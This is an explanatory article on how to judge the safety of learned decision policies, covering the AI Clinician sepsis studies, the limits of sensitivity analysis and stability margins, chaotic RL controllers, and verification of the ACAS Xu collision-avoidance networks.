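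Confounding can also explain why mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's. When Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses, they found the U-shaped curve expected of a good policy, with its lowest point at zero, for a learned policy, a policy that chose doses at random, and one that never treated anybody. Most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with those the sickest patients received, so the patients with large gaps were mostly those already likely to die.

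### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Analysts can't adjust for a confounder that nobody recorded, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain a result. In this form of sensitivity analysis, they vary an assumption about missing information instead of a measured input.

Suppose 10% of patients die when their care matches a policy's recommendations and 20% die when it doesn't. Could a hidden condition explain this if the recommendations made no difference? Let the condition be a times as common among the unmatched patients, and let it multiply the risk of death by b. The distortion is greatest when every unmatched patient has the condition and a fraction 1/a of the matched patients do. The ratio between the two death rates is then

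b / (1 + (b − 1)/a) = ab / (a + b − 1)

If a and b are equal, both must be at least 3.4 for this ratio to reach 2. One can be smaller if the other is larger. A weaker hidden condition could explain part of the difference but not all.

Whether 3.4 is reassuring depends on the illness. In the drug example, severe illness was four times as common among treated patients and multiplied an untreated patient's risk of death by five, so it could have distorted the comparison by a factor of up to 2.5, more than enough to explain a halving of mortality. The result would be much harder to dismiss if explaining it away required a hidden cause that was 20 times as common in one group and multiplied the risk by 20.

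According to Gottesman and colleagues, no statistical test can establish that the records contain every confounder, so people who know the illness have to judge whether anything important is missing. For example, a doctor may have given a patient more fluid because the patient looked grey and confused, but never recorded the reason.

A hidden cause produces larger errors when treatment involves a sequence of decisions. If it makes the estimated probability of the doctors' choice wrong by a factor of 1.2 at each step, always in the same direction, that patient's weight in the estimate is wrong by a factor of 6.2 after ten decisions. Long sequences also leave few patients whose treatment matches the new policy, unless that policy is close to the doctors' own. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, conclude from this that learning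 from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, rather than for discovering new treatments.

### Checking for obviously dangerous doses

Another approach is to look for recommendations that are dangerous regardless of the policy's average value. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician. The team included three of its original developers. With the help of clinical experts, they defined four unsafe scenarios and counted how often the recorded doctors made each unsafe choice:

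| Patient's condition | Unsafe choice | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% of 29,089 decisions |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% of 661 |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid | 37.4% of 9,409 |

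The AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe choices than the doctors in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, which covered patients with low blood pressure and too little fluid, the difference was not statistically significant. Across all four, doctors made 21,489 unsafe choices and the AI Clinician made 20,079. Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe choice, which reduced its total to 18,929.

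This test avoids the weighting problem because it needs only the policy's recommendation in each recorded state. A bad recommendation is visible even if no doctor ever followed it. But the improvement over the doctors was only 12%. Festor and colleagues also counted the retrained policy's choices in its own training records, using the same four scenarios they had penalised. The recorded states resulted from the doctors' treatment, so the test doesn't show which states the policy's own doses would lead to.

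A policy that makes fewer "unsafe" choices than doctors could be correcting mistakes or overriding good decisions. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, and some of them probably had reasons that the records omit. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may tolerate it in patients who are otherwise fairly well. Some patients near the end of life probably also remained in the data, despite efforts to exclude them. A doctor may deliberately raise blood pressure after certain kinds of brain haemorrhage.

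Festor and colleagues didn't examine what happened to patients after safe and unsafe choices, and they call their approach "necessary but not sufficient". They estimated the policies' overall values: 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If the scale still ran from −100 for death to 100 for survival, these figures would mean almost no patients would die under the original AI Clinician, while half died under the doctors. But only about 19% of patients in the original Boston data had died within 90 days, so the count of unsafe choices is much better evidence than these values.

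### Accurate predictions that cause harm

A correct prediction can also lead to a harmful treatment decision. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only patients with good predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter survival, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help most.

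Some illustrative numbers show why an accuracy check can miss this. Suppose the hospital used to treat everyone, and half of its patients have each type of tumour:

| | Six-month survival before the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70% (treated) | 70% (treated) |
| Fast-growing tumour | 50% (treated) | 30% (untreated) |

Using the model now causes 20 extra deaths within six months for every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, yet the model distinguishes survivors from non-survivors better than before. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died (counting ties as half), rises from 0.60 to 0.70. It rises because withholding treatment has widened the gap between the groups, which helped make the prediction come true.

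Checking calibration would at least detect a change. If a model is calibrated, half of the patients with a predicted 50% chance of survival survive. Here only 30% of them now survive. But calibration can also get worse when using a model helps patients. If doctors give preventive drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of them have one, and the original predictions become too high.

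van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not improved any treatment decisions. Either the treatments stayed the same, or they changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. The proof covers a simple case with one yes-or-no feature, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the example is enough to show that accuracy after deployment can't by itself establish safety.

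Retraining would hide the harm. A model trained on the new records would predict 30% survival for fast-growing tumours and be perfectly calibrated, but it would still recommend no treatment.

### What trials have shown so far

van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which chance decides which care-givers have access to the model. Researchers then compare the average outcomes of the two groups' patients. Randomisation balances hidden differences between the groups on average, so nobody has to guess how ill the patients were. It does take many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%, a trial that randomises individual patients needs about 6,000 in each group, and one that randomises care-givers usually needs more.

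Such evidence is still scarce in intensive care. A review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, concludes that most evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment is retrospective and useful mainly for generating hypotheses. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) warn that earlier work on offline reinforcement learning in health care often used methods that could overfit policies and evaluate them inaccurately.

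Some researchers have tested the AI Clinician's advice on doctors rather than patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes one such experiment, which used 24 patient scenarios. A doctor may catch a bad recommendation or follow it, so it matters whether advice changes prescriptions. This kind of study can measure that, but not whether the changed prescription helps a patient.

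Newer systems are still evaluated with the same kinds of comparison. VentPilot, published in October 2026, uses offline reinforcement learning to recommend ventilator settings. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) reports that patients whose care more closely resembled its recommendations had 5.0 more days without a ventilator in one group of 283 patients and 3.1 more in another of 1,011. The researchers weighted the comparison but did not assign any patients to follow VentPilot's advice. Patients who are easier to treat may be more likely to receive the recommended settings, which could explain the difference.

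Research on when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor that doctors often add when the first drug is not enough, shows why trials matter. The OVISS study used reinforcement learning to work out the timing. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* describes a link between earlier use and fewer deaths, and notes that no randomised trial had identified the best time to start. In November 2026, Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* reported that earlier vasopressin does not reduce mortality in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. This weakens the general case for earlier treatment, although a rule that chooses the right moment for each patient could still help.

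## Sensitivity analysis and the failures it misses

Most sensitivity analyses vary known inputs or parameters rather than the strength of a hidden cause. For example, analysts might change a car's speed, the grip of the road or the error in the measured distance, and check how close the car comes to an obstacle.

Low sensitivity shows only that a policy would behave in nearly the same way under slightly different conditions, not that its behavior is safe. A policy that never brakes is completely insensitive to its inputs, and it hits every obstacle in its path. If developers already know that a policy is safe at the nominal point, low sensitivity may show that it is also safe at nearby points. How near those points must be depends on how the developers measured sensitivity.

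### What the main methods measure

| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Derivative at the nominal point | How fast does the output change when one input changes very slightly? |
| One factor at a time | How far does the output move when one input goes to its extremes and the others stay at the nominal point? |
| Variance-based global analysis | When all the inputs vary, how much of the output's variance comes from each input or combination? |
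| Gain margin | How much stronger or weaker can a machine's response to commands become before the closed loop is unstable? |

The toy car's stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is its speed and b is its braking deceleration. At the nominal values of v = 20 m/s and b = 8 m/s², this is 25 m. The derivative with respect to b is −v²/(2b²), or about −3.1, so losing 1 m/s² of braking adds roughly 3.1 m. This linear estimate is accurate only for small changes. On a wet road that allows 5 m/s² of braking, it gives a stopping distance of 34 m, but the true distance is 40 m.

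Testing one factor at a time uses larger steps, but it can miss failures that occur only when two factors change together. Suppose the car starts braking 35 m from the obstacle, its speed could be as high as 22 m/s and its deceleration as low as 6 m/s². At 22 m/s with good brakes it stops in 30 m, and at 20 m/s with weak brakes it stops in 33 m, so it passes both tests. At 22 m/s with weak brakes it needs 40 m, and it hits the obstacle at 8 m/s. The two inputs interact, meaning that changing both has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. In this case, adding the separate effects would still have predicted a collision, because it gives a stopping distance of 38.6 m.

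A variance-based analysis changes all the inputs at once, over their whole ranges, and divides up the variance of the output y. The first-order index of an input xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var( E[y | xᵢ] ) / Var(y)

where E[y | xᵢ] is the average output for a given value of xᵢ. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, explain it as the expected fraction of the variance that would disappear if we could fix that input. Higher-order indices measure interactions. Analysts use these results to decide which inputs to measure more accurately, and a surprisingly large index can also reveal a mistake in the model.

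Gain margins come from control engineering. Suppose a car's distance x from the middle of its lane grows by 10% per step without steering, and the policy applies a correction of 0.6x. If the steering responds g times as strongly as the designers assumed, then

x' = (1.1 − 0.6g)x

The deviation dies out if the number in brackets is between −1 and 1, so g must be between about 0.17 and 3.5. This calculation proves stability for every gain in that range, provided the equation describes the car correctly.

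### Two gain errors on a spinning satellite

Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, describe a satellite that spins around its axis of symmetry. A controller applies torques around the other two axes to stop unwanted rotation there. Let x and y be the two unwanted rotation rates, and suppose that the torques are 1 + δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times as strong as the model predicts. For a spin rate of a = 10, the equations are

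rate of change of x = −(1 + δ₁)x − 10δ₁y

rate of change of y = 10δ₂x − (1 + δ₂)y

With no gain errors, the rotations x and y die away independently. If only the first gain is wrong, y affects x but not the reverse, so y dies away as before and x follows. If both gains are wrong, x and y affect each other and can keep growing.

The rotations grow or shrink in proportion to eˢᵗ, where t is time and s is a solution of

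s² + (2 + δ₁ + δ₂)s + 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + 101δ₁δ₂ = 0

The satellite is stable if both solutions have negative real parts. When δ₂ = 0, the equation factors into (s + 1)(s + 1 + δ₁) = 0, whose solutions are −1 and −(1 + δ₁). Both are negative for any positive gain, so the first gain can rise without limit without making the satellite unstable. By symmetry, the same is true of the second gain when δ₁ = 0.

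Now let the gains be 0.9 and 1.1, so that δ₁ = −0.1 and δ₂ = 0.1. The two errors cancel in the sums, but their product is −0.01, which the equation multiplies by 101:

s² + 2s + 1 − 1.01 = s² + 2s − 0.01 = 0

The solutions are −1 ± √1.01, or about −2.005 and +0.005, which match the values in MathWorks' *MIMO Stability Margins for Spinning Satellite*. One is positive, so the unwanted rotation doubles about every 140 seconds. With gains of 0.8 and 1.2, it doubles about every 0.7 seconds.

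A test that varies one gain at a time gives the best possible result for each channel, but two 10% errors together are enough to destabilise the satellite. A NASA workshop lecture, *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025), calls the margins from such tests "overly optimistic". Engineers still report them, for example in *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026).

A variance-based analysis would reveal the interaction. If both errors are spread evenly between −10% and +10%, about 94% of the variance in the equation's constant term comes from the product δ₁δ₂, and less than 3% comes from each error alone. But random tests of stability over the same range would probably miss the instability, because only about one combination in 40,000 is unstable. If the errors can reach 20%, about a fifth of the combinations are unstable, and a handful of tests would probably find one.

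### The corners of a ten-dimensional cube

An engineer can easily test the combinations of two gains, but with more inputs, testing one at a time leaves out nearly all the combinations. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) shows this with a geometric argument. If every input is rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with the nominal point at 0, the possible combinations form a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre of the cube can reach the middle of a face but never goes towards a corner, so all the tested points lie inside the ball that just touches the faces.

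| Number of inputs | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

In ten dimensions the cube has 1,024 corners, each about three times as far from the centre as the farthest tested point. Near the corners, many inputs are close to their extremes at once. Saltelli and colleagues add that even 0.25% overstates the share of the cube that was tested, because the tested points form only a cross inside the ball.

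An analyst who never changes two inputs together learns nothing about their interaction. The volume comparison slightly misplaces this problem, since a thousand random points don't fill any volume either. If the model is linear, there are no interactions, and ten separate tests are enough to work out the output at every corner. Saltelli and colleagues accept this exception, but when they reviewed 280 highly cited papers, they could confirm that the model was linear in only 7% and found it clearly nonlinear in 61%.

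In that review, 34% of the papers varied one factor at a time and 41% used global methods. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) gave a far more alarming figure of 96% flawed analyses, but it relied on a keyword count. Less prominent papers may well do worse than those in the review, though. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) reports that most people outside the field still understand "sensitivity analysis" to mean changing one variable at a time. This method is attractive because it takes little computation and any change in the output must come from the one input that moved. By contrast, *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) rates the computation required for variance-based indices as high.

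Testing all the corners would not be enough either, because the error in predictor B that causes the crash occurs between the extreme gaps of 0 and 100 m.

### Actions that change all at once

A policy that switches between actions can make a derivative useless. The toy car switches from coasting to full braking at a predicted gap of 27 m. At a predicted gap of 30 m, a change of 1 cm has no effect on the action, so the derivative is zero. It stays zero down to 27 m, where it does not exist. Varying the prediction by 2 m would also have no effect, but predictor B's error is 3 m, which equals the distance from 30 m to the switch.

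It is more useful to ask how far the input can move before the action changes. Suppose the policy estimates a value for each action, and an error of 1 m in the gap can change each value by at most L. If the best action is ahead of the next best by m, the choice can't change while the error is below

m / (2L)

because, in the worst case, the best action loses value while the other one gains it. With m = 3 and L = 0.5 per metre, this radius is 3 m. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, describe an earlier method by Wu and colleagues that calculates such a radius for neural networks. It first averages each action's value over many noisy copies of the input, which limits how abruptly the values can change.

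Within the radius, the action is guaranteed to stay the same, but it may be the wrong action. Suppose the true gap is 27 m and predictor B gives 30 m. The policy coasts, as it would at any predicted gap between 27 and 33 m, and the car crashes even though the radius is correct. To use the radius as evidence of safety, developers must also know that the prediction error is smaller than the radius. They can then conclude that the policy takes the same action as it would with the true gap, and check whether that action is safe.

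### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Sensitivity analysis also cannot detect the effect of a factor it holds fixed. An analyst might vary the car's speed, the road's grip and the error in the predicted gap but forget the delay before the brakes respond. If braking starts two tenths of a second late, the car crashes even with perfect predictions, as it did with predictor B.

Optimising a controller does not protect it from changes that its designers did not account for. The control theorist John Doyle showed this in 1978 with a small example, which Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) revisit in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The system has two state variables and is unstable without control. The controller receives only a noisy measurement of one variable, so it must estimate the other. The designers know the equations and the amount of noise exactly,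 and choose the controller that minimises, on average, a combination of squared deviations and squared control effort.

Such a controller would stay stable at any gain above half its nominal value if it could observe the full state, but it has no guaranteed margin when it must estimate the state. In Venkataraman and Seiler's version of the example, the optimal controller is stable only for gains between 0.9802 and 1.0007, so an actuator that responds 0.1% more strongly than the model predicts would make the system unstable.

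Doyle's algebra shows why no minimum margin exists. In his original version, the system is unstable if the gain exceeds

1 + 1/(df), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

Here σ is the strength of the random disturbances and q is the penalty on deviations. If both are 1,000, then d and f are about 33.7, and the limit is 1.0009. Raising either σ or q brings the limit closer to 1, so penalising deviations more heavily in the hope of tighter control makes the controller more fragile.

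Reinforcement learning can find the same kind of controller. Venkataraman and Seiler started from 30,000 random policies and improved each one in 100 steps. The best had an average cost about 8% above the optimum, but it would become unstable if the gain were only 1.1% too high. More test runs at the nominal gain would only confirm its low average cost.

In this example, adding more random disturbances during training makes the margin even smaller. The disturbances push the system from outside, whereas a wrong gain changes how it responds to the controller's own actions. When Venkataraman and Seiler varied the gain itself during training, the margin grew as they increased the variation up to 40%, but average performance worsened. Developers can use this remedy only for factors they have thought to vary.

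### Disasters that hardly affect the variance

Even a global sensitivity analysis that covers every factor and all their interactions can be misleading about safety. Its indices divide the output's variance among the factors, and a very rare event contributes almost nothing to that variance.

Suppose a car normally stops 10 m short of an obstacle. Differences in grip change this distance by up to 2 m either way, with a standard deviation of 1 m. In one run in a million, a sensor fails and the car needs 15 m more to stop, so it crashes. The variance due to grip is 1 m², while the variance due to the sensor failure is about 15² × 10⁻⁶, or 0.0002 m². Grip therefore accounts for 99.98% of the variance, even though the sensor failure causes every crash.

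Analysts commonly fix an input at its nominal value and leave it out of further study when its index is small, a practice that here would exclude the only cause of crashes.

The analyst could instead score each run 1 if it ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, then divide the variance of that score among the inputs. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) uses this approach for engineering structures. In the example, the sensor failure would account for all of the variance. According to *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023), this analysis requires almost no extra computation once a set of failed runs is available. But testers still have to collect those runs, so the indices are useful for explaining failures already found and much less useful for discovering new ones.

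### Walkers that amplify a tiny change

A small effect on one action can also become a large effect on the whole run. The maximal Lyapunov exponent measures how fast this happens. Start two runs a tiny distance e₀ apart, and let eₜ be the distance between them after t steps. The exponent is

λ = (1/t) × ln(eₜ/e₀)

for a vanishingly small e₀ and a very long run. If every step multiplies a deviation by a, then λ = ln a, so a = 0.9 gives −0.105 and a = 1.1 gives +0.095. A system is chaotic if λ is positive but the runs remain within a bounded region, where they keep separating without ever flying off.

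Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that successful learned policies often make a simulated robot's motion chaotic. In one test, they changed the starting angle of a two-legged walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees, with no randomness in the trained policy or the simulator. After about 50 steps, the runs had clearly separated, and their total rewards differed significantly.

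They then estimated exponents for three learning algorithms on seven tasks, training each combination three times. On the four harder tasks, which involved walkers and a running "cheetah", all three algorithms produced chaos. On the simpler tasks, two of the algorithms produced stable behaviour and the third, Dreamer V3, was mildly chaotic. When they switched the controllers off, the exponent was zero in every task, so the chaos came from the policies.

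Dreamer V3 scored 949 out of 1,000 for walking, with an exponent λ of 0.161. At that rate, a deviation grows by about 18% in one step, which might look harmless in a sensitivity test, but by a factor of about 3,200 in 50 steps. Making the initial error ten times smaller delays the divergence by only 14 steps. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes 1/λ, about six steps here, as the horizon beyond which predictions are effectively meaningless. This is a little too pessimistic if the starting state is known very accurately, since a tiny error can grow for several times that long before it matters.

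A chaotic policy can be safe, so Young and Pugeault's conclusion that with such a policy "safe and reliable behaviour cannot be guaranteed" is too strong as a general claim. The rule x' = 4x(1 − x), started from any x between 0 and 1, is a standard example of chaos. Small errors double at each step on average, but x always stays between 0 and 1. If the unsafe set is x > 1, every run is safe, even though nobody can predict where x will be after 100 steps. In Young and Pugeault's own tests, Dreamer V3 scored 979 out of 1,000 points at balancing a pole on a cart while moving chaotically within a high-reward region. A policy can also be unsafe without being chaotic. For example, a policy that steers a car into the same parked truck from every starting position has a negative Lyapunov exponent.

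Chaos weakens the evidence from individual simulated runs, because the real machine will not follow the same path. Total reward can also vary chaotically. When Young and Pugeault varied the size of a tiny initial push, some sizes led to a far lower reward, although the policy performed well on average.

Their remedy penalises Dreamer V3 during training when several predictions of the same future diverge. It cut the exponent from 0.169 to 0.065 for standing but only from 0.161 to 0.141 for walking, and the exponent rose in one of the seven tasks. With noisy observations, policies trained this way earned more reward in four of six tasks and about the same in the other two. The method uses the learned model to measure divergence, so it may work less well where that model is inaccurate.

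### What worst-case methods prove

An engineer can define a set of permitted changes and prove that none of them makes the system unstable, rather than test only a sample. The gain margin does this for a single gain. Real machines also respond earlier or later than the model predicts, and the phase margin is the largest such shift, expressed as an angle, that the system can tolerate. Calculating the two margins separately has the same weakness as testing one factor at a time. Seiler and colleagues describe a control loop that tolerates gains from 0.2 to 2.1, or a phase shift of 45 degrees, but becomes unstable after a small change in both at once.

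The disk margin covers changes in gain and phase together. It represents them by a complex number f, which is 1 if the model is exact, and finds the largest disk of values around 1 for which the loop is stable. For a symmetric disk of size α, the gain can vary between (2 − α)/(2 + α) and (2 + α)/(2 − α). A linear system's rates of growth and decay change continuously with f, so the loop cannot become unstable without first reaching a point where some oscillation neither grows nor dies away. If no f inside the disk produces such an oscillation at any frequency, the loop is stable for every f inside the disk, including the infinitely many values that nobody tested.

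To find the margin when several channels vary at once, engineers use the structured singular value, μ. At each frequency, μ is 1 divided by the size of the smallest combination of changes that brings the system to the edge of instability. The margin, α, is 1 divided by the largest μ at any frequency. For the satellite, α = 0.0997, so both gains can vary independently between 0.905 and 1.105. This range excludes the dangerous pair of 0.9 and 1.1, because 0.9 is too low. If the two sensor channels can also be wrong, the permitted error falls to about 5%.

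Calculating μ exactly is difficult, so software computes a lower and an upper bound on the margin. For the satellite, MathWorks gets 0.0997 and 0.0999, which are close enough to treat as exact. In *Robust H∞ Controller Design For INDI-Controlled Quadrotor Using Online Parameter Identification* (2026), however, the bounds did not converge, and the lower bound left open whether a small drone met its phase requirement in the worst case. The designers accepted the lower figure to avoid an overly conservative controller, which may have been sensible but did not prove that the drone met the requirement.

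Even a tight bound applies only to the model. As *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) points out, the disk margin relies on a linear model, which limits its use for real systems. Engineers can approximate a nonlinear system with a linear one around an operating point, but the margin then describes behaviour only near that point. Without a model, they must estimate margins from experiments, as *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) does. A stable system can also be unsafe, because a deviation that eventually dies out may first grow large enough to make a car hit a wall.

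Newer methods can analyse a neural network and a nonlinear model directly. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, trained a network to balance a simulated inverted pendulum. They proved that it keeps the pendulum stable within a region around the upright position even if the applied torque has an error of up to 25% that may vary over time. The proof also shows that the state never leaves the region, which is much closer to a safety guarantee than stability alone. An older method based on cruder approximations could certify a region only about a tenth as large.

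Junnarkar and colleagues searched for counterexamples during training, because random samples can miss thin regions where the condition fails, like the unstable corners in the satellite example. After training, a verification program checked the whole region except a tiny area around the upright position. Training and verification took nearly two hours for a pendulum with one joint, and the result assumes the stated mass, length and friction.

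Other certificates cover errors in what the policy observes. Li and colleagues add random noise to a policy's observations and calculate a lower bound on the resulting policy's average reward when the total observation error over a run stays within a fixed limit. This bound limits the probability of a crash only if crashes reduce the reward enough. Suppose a run without a crash earns at most 100 points, and the certified average is 90. If a run with a crash earns at most −900, the crash probability can't exceed 1%. If such a run can still earn 50 points, the same bound allows a crash probability of up to 20%.

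A policy can also use an error bound when it chooses an action. Li and colleagues describe a method by Lütjens and colleagues that considers every state consistent with the observation and picks the action with the best guaranteed value. With predictor B and an assumed error of up to 3 m, the toy car would treat a predicted gap of 30 m as possibly 27 m. It would brake at the right moment and stop 2 m short of the obstacle. If the assumed error were at most 2 m, the car would coast once more, brake at 25 m, and stop just as it touched the obstacle.

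## Proving a single decision safe and proving the whole loop safe

A proof about a neural network can cover a single decision or every run of the system the network controls. The radius within which an error can't change a policy's action applies to one decision. Junnarkar and colleagues' proof that a pendulum never leaves a certain region covers every run that starts there. Only a proof about whole runs can certify a policy, but proofs about single decisions are much easier to obtain. The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu shows how large the difference can be.

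### A 2-gigabyte table and 45 networks

ACAS X is a family of systems that detect an impending mid-air collision and advise a manoeuvre. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain that the designers of ACAS X calculate the advice in advance. The designers assign a large penalty to a collision and a small one to an alert, work backward from the moment of collision, and store the expected penalty for each manoeuvre in each situation in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest expected penalty.

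ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its table of horizontal turns takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table in under 3 megabytes. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the networks performed as well as the table in simulation.

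The system takes as input the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Every second, one of the networks scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict (no turn required), weak left or weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or strong right (3 degrees per second).

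This neural-network version is an early research prototype, not the deployed system. Katz and colleagues describe ACAS X as using the table and treat neural compression as a research topic. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) also describes the ACAS Xu logic as a set of large tables, and proposes compressing them with binary decision diagrams, which Burch and colleagues used to check circuits.

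### Correct advice that comes too late

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method for proving statements about a single output of these networks. Each network has 300 units that leave a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once we fix which of these each unit does, the network is linear and standard methods can check it. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, but the method eliminates large groups of them at once. These are some of the properties that the researchers tested:

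| Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Intruder far away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
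| Intruder near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network tested |

The researchers judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory. The violation in the last row was a real defect, an input for which the network's output differed from the table's.

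Such proofs have become much faster. The checks in the first row took about 110 hours of computing in 2017. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks in that year's contest, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. The rules allowed at most six hours for the whole set.

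Even a complete set of such proofs would not show that the aircraft avoid each other. The third row covers aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 ft apart that are flying almost directly towards each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 ft/s. They will meet in less than a second. The proof correctly establishes that the network advises a turn, but even a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 20 ft sideways in that time. If both are at the same altitude, the state is already unsafe, because they will pass within 500 ft of each other whatever the network advises.

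### Working backward from every collision

Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove the complete system safe in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They count a collision whenever the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally and have no vertical separation. The aviation term for this is a near mid-air collision, and according to Katz and colleagues, the aircraft actually hit each other in fewer than one in ten such events.

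Bak and Tran assumed that the sensors are perfect, that the system's own aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, that both aircraft keep a constant speed, and that the intruder flies straight. Real conditions are harder, but a system should at least be safe under these. Some assumption about the intruder is unavoidable, because no advice can protect an aircraft from a faster one that is steered to hit it.

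Their method searches backward from the collisions:

1. Take all possible collision states and divide them into cells by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the altitude difference is changing. The first attempt had 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate every state the aircraft could have been in one second earlier. This calculation is exact, because the previous advisory determines how the aircraft turned during that second.
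3. Run the networks on those earlier states. Keep the states where a network gives the advisory that leads into the cell, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat from the states that remain.
5. Stop when none remain, which proves the cell unreachable, or when one of them is more than 60,760 ft (11.5 miles) from the intruder. Encounters start beyond that distance, so the second outcome means that the system can reach a collision from a permitted starting state.

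The same search works for the toy car. Suppose its top speed is 20 m/s and it either coasts or brakes fully. At 24 m and 20 m/s, it can no longer stop in time. It can only have reached this state by coasting from 26 m. With exact predictions, the policy brakes at 26 m, so the search discards that state and has no earlier states left to check. With predictor B, the policy coasts at 26 m and every greater distance, so the search leads back to a permitted start.

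This search follows only the actions of the policy under test, whereas the earlier procedure for finding safe states considers every action that any policy could take. The search therefore shows whether the tested policy can crash, but not whether a crash was avoidable.

Each cell contains infinitely many states, so Bak and Tran analyse a version of the system that rounds positions, speeds and headings before they enter the network. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, so the method only has to run it on those. If the method finds a collision in the rounded version, it replays the run from the same starting state with the original network. If the original avoids the collision, the method makes the rounding finer and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually finds a collision in the original system or proves the rounded one safe.

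### Collisions in under a minute

The first attempt covered the full range of speeds, and the search usually found a collision in the original system within a minute.

In one case, the system's own aircraft was flying at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The network advised a right turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the two aircraft still came within about 310 ft of each other. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range so that the turn can start earlier. But the system's own aircraft had about 50 seconds left, enough to fly 7,000 ft, so a different series of turns would almost certainly have avoided the collision.

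Another case is more worrying because the system caused the collision. The intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100 ft/s, and the slower aircraft was already moving away from its path. If both had flown straight from the published starting positions, they would have passed more than 4,000 ft apart. Instead, the network advised a right turn and kept the slower aircraft turning for almost a minute, until it was back in the intruder's path and about 250 ft away.

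A system can cause a collision and still score well on the usual safety measure. Katz and colleagues explain that aviation authorities accept the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. If a system prevents 100 collisions and causes one, its risk ratio is still excellent. That may be a good reason to install the system, but it does not show that the system never causes a collision.

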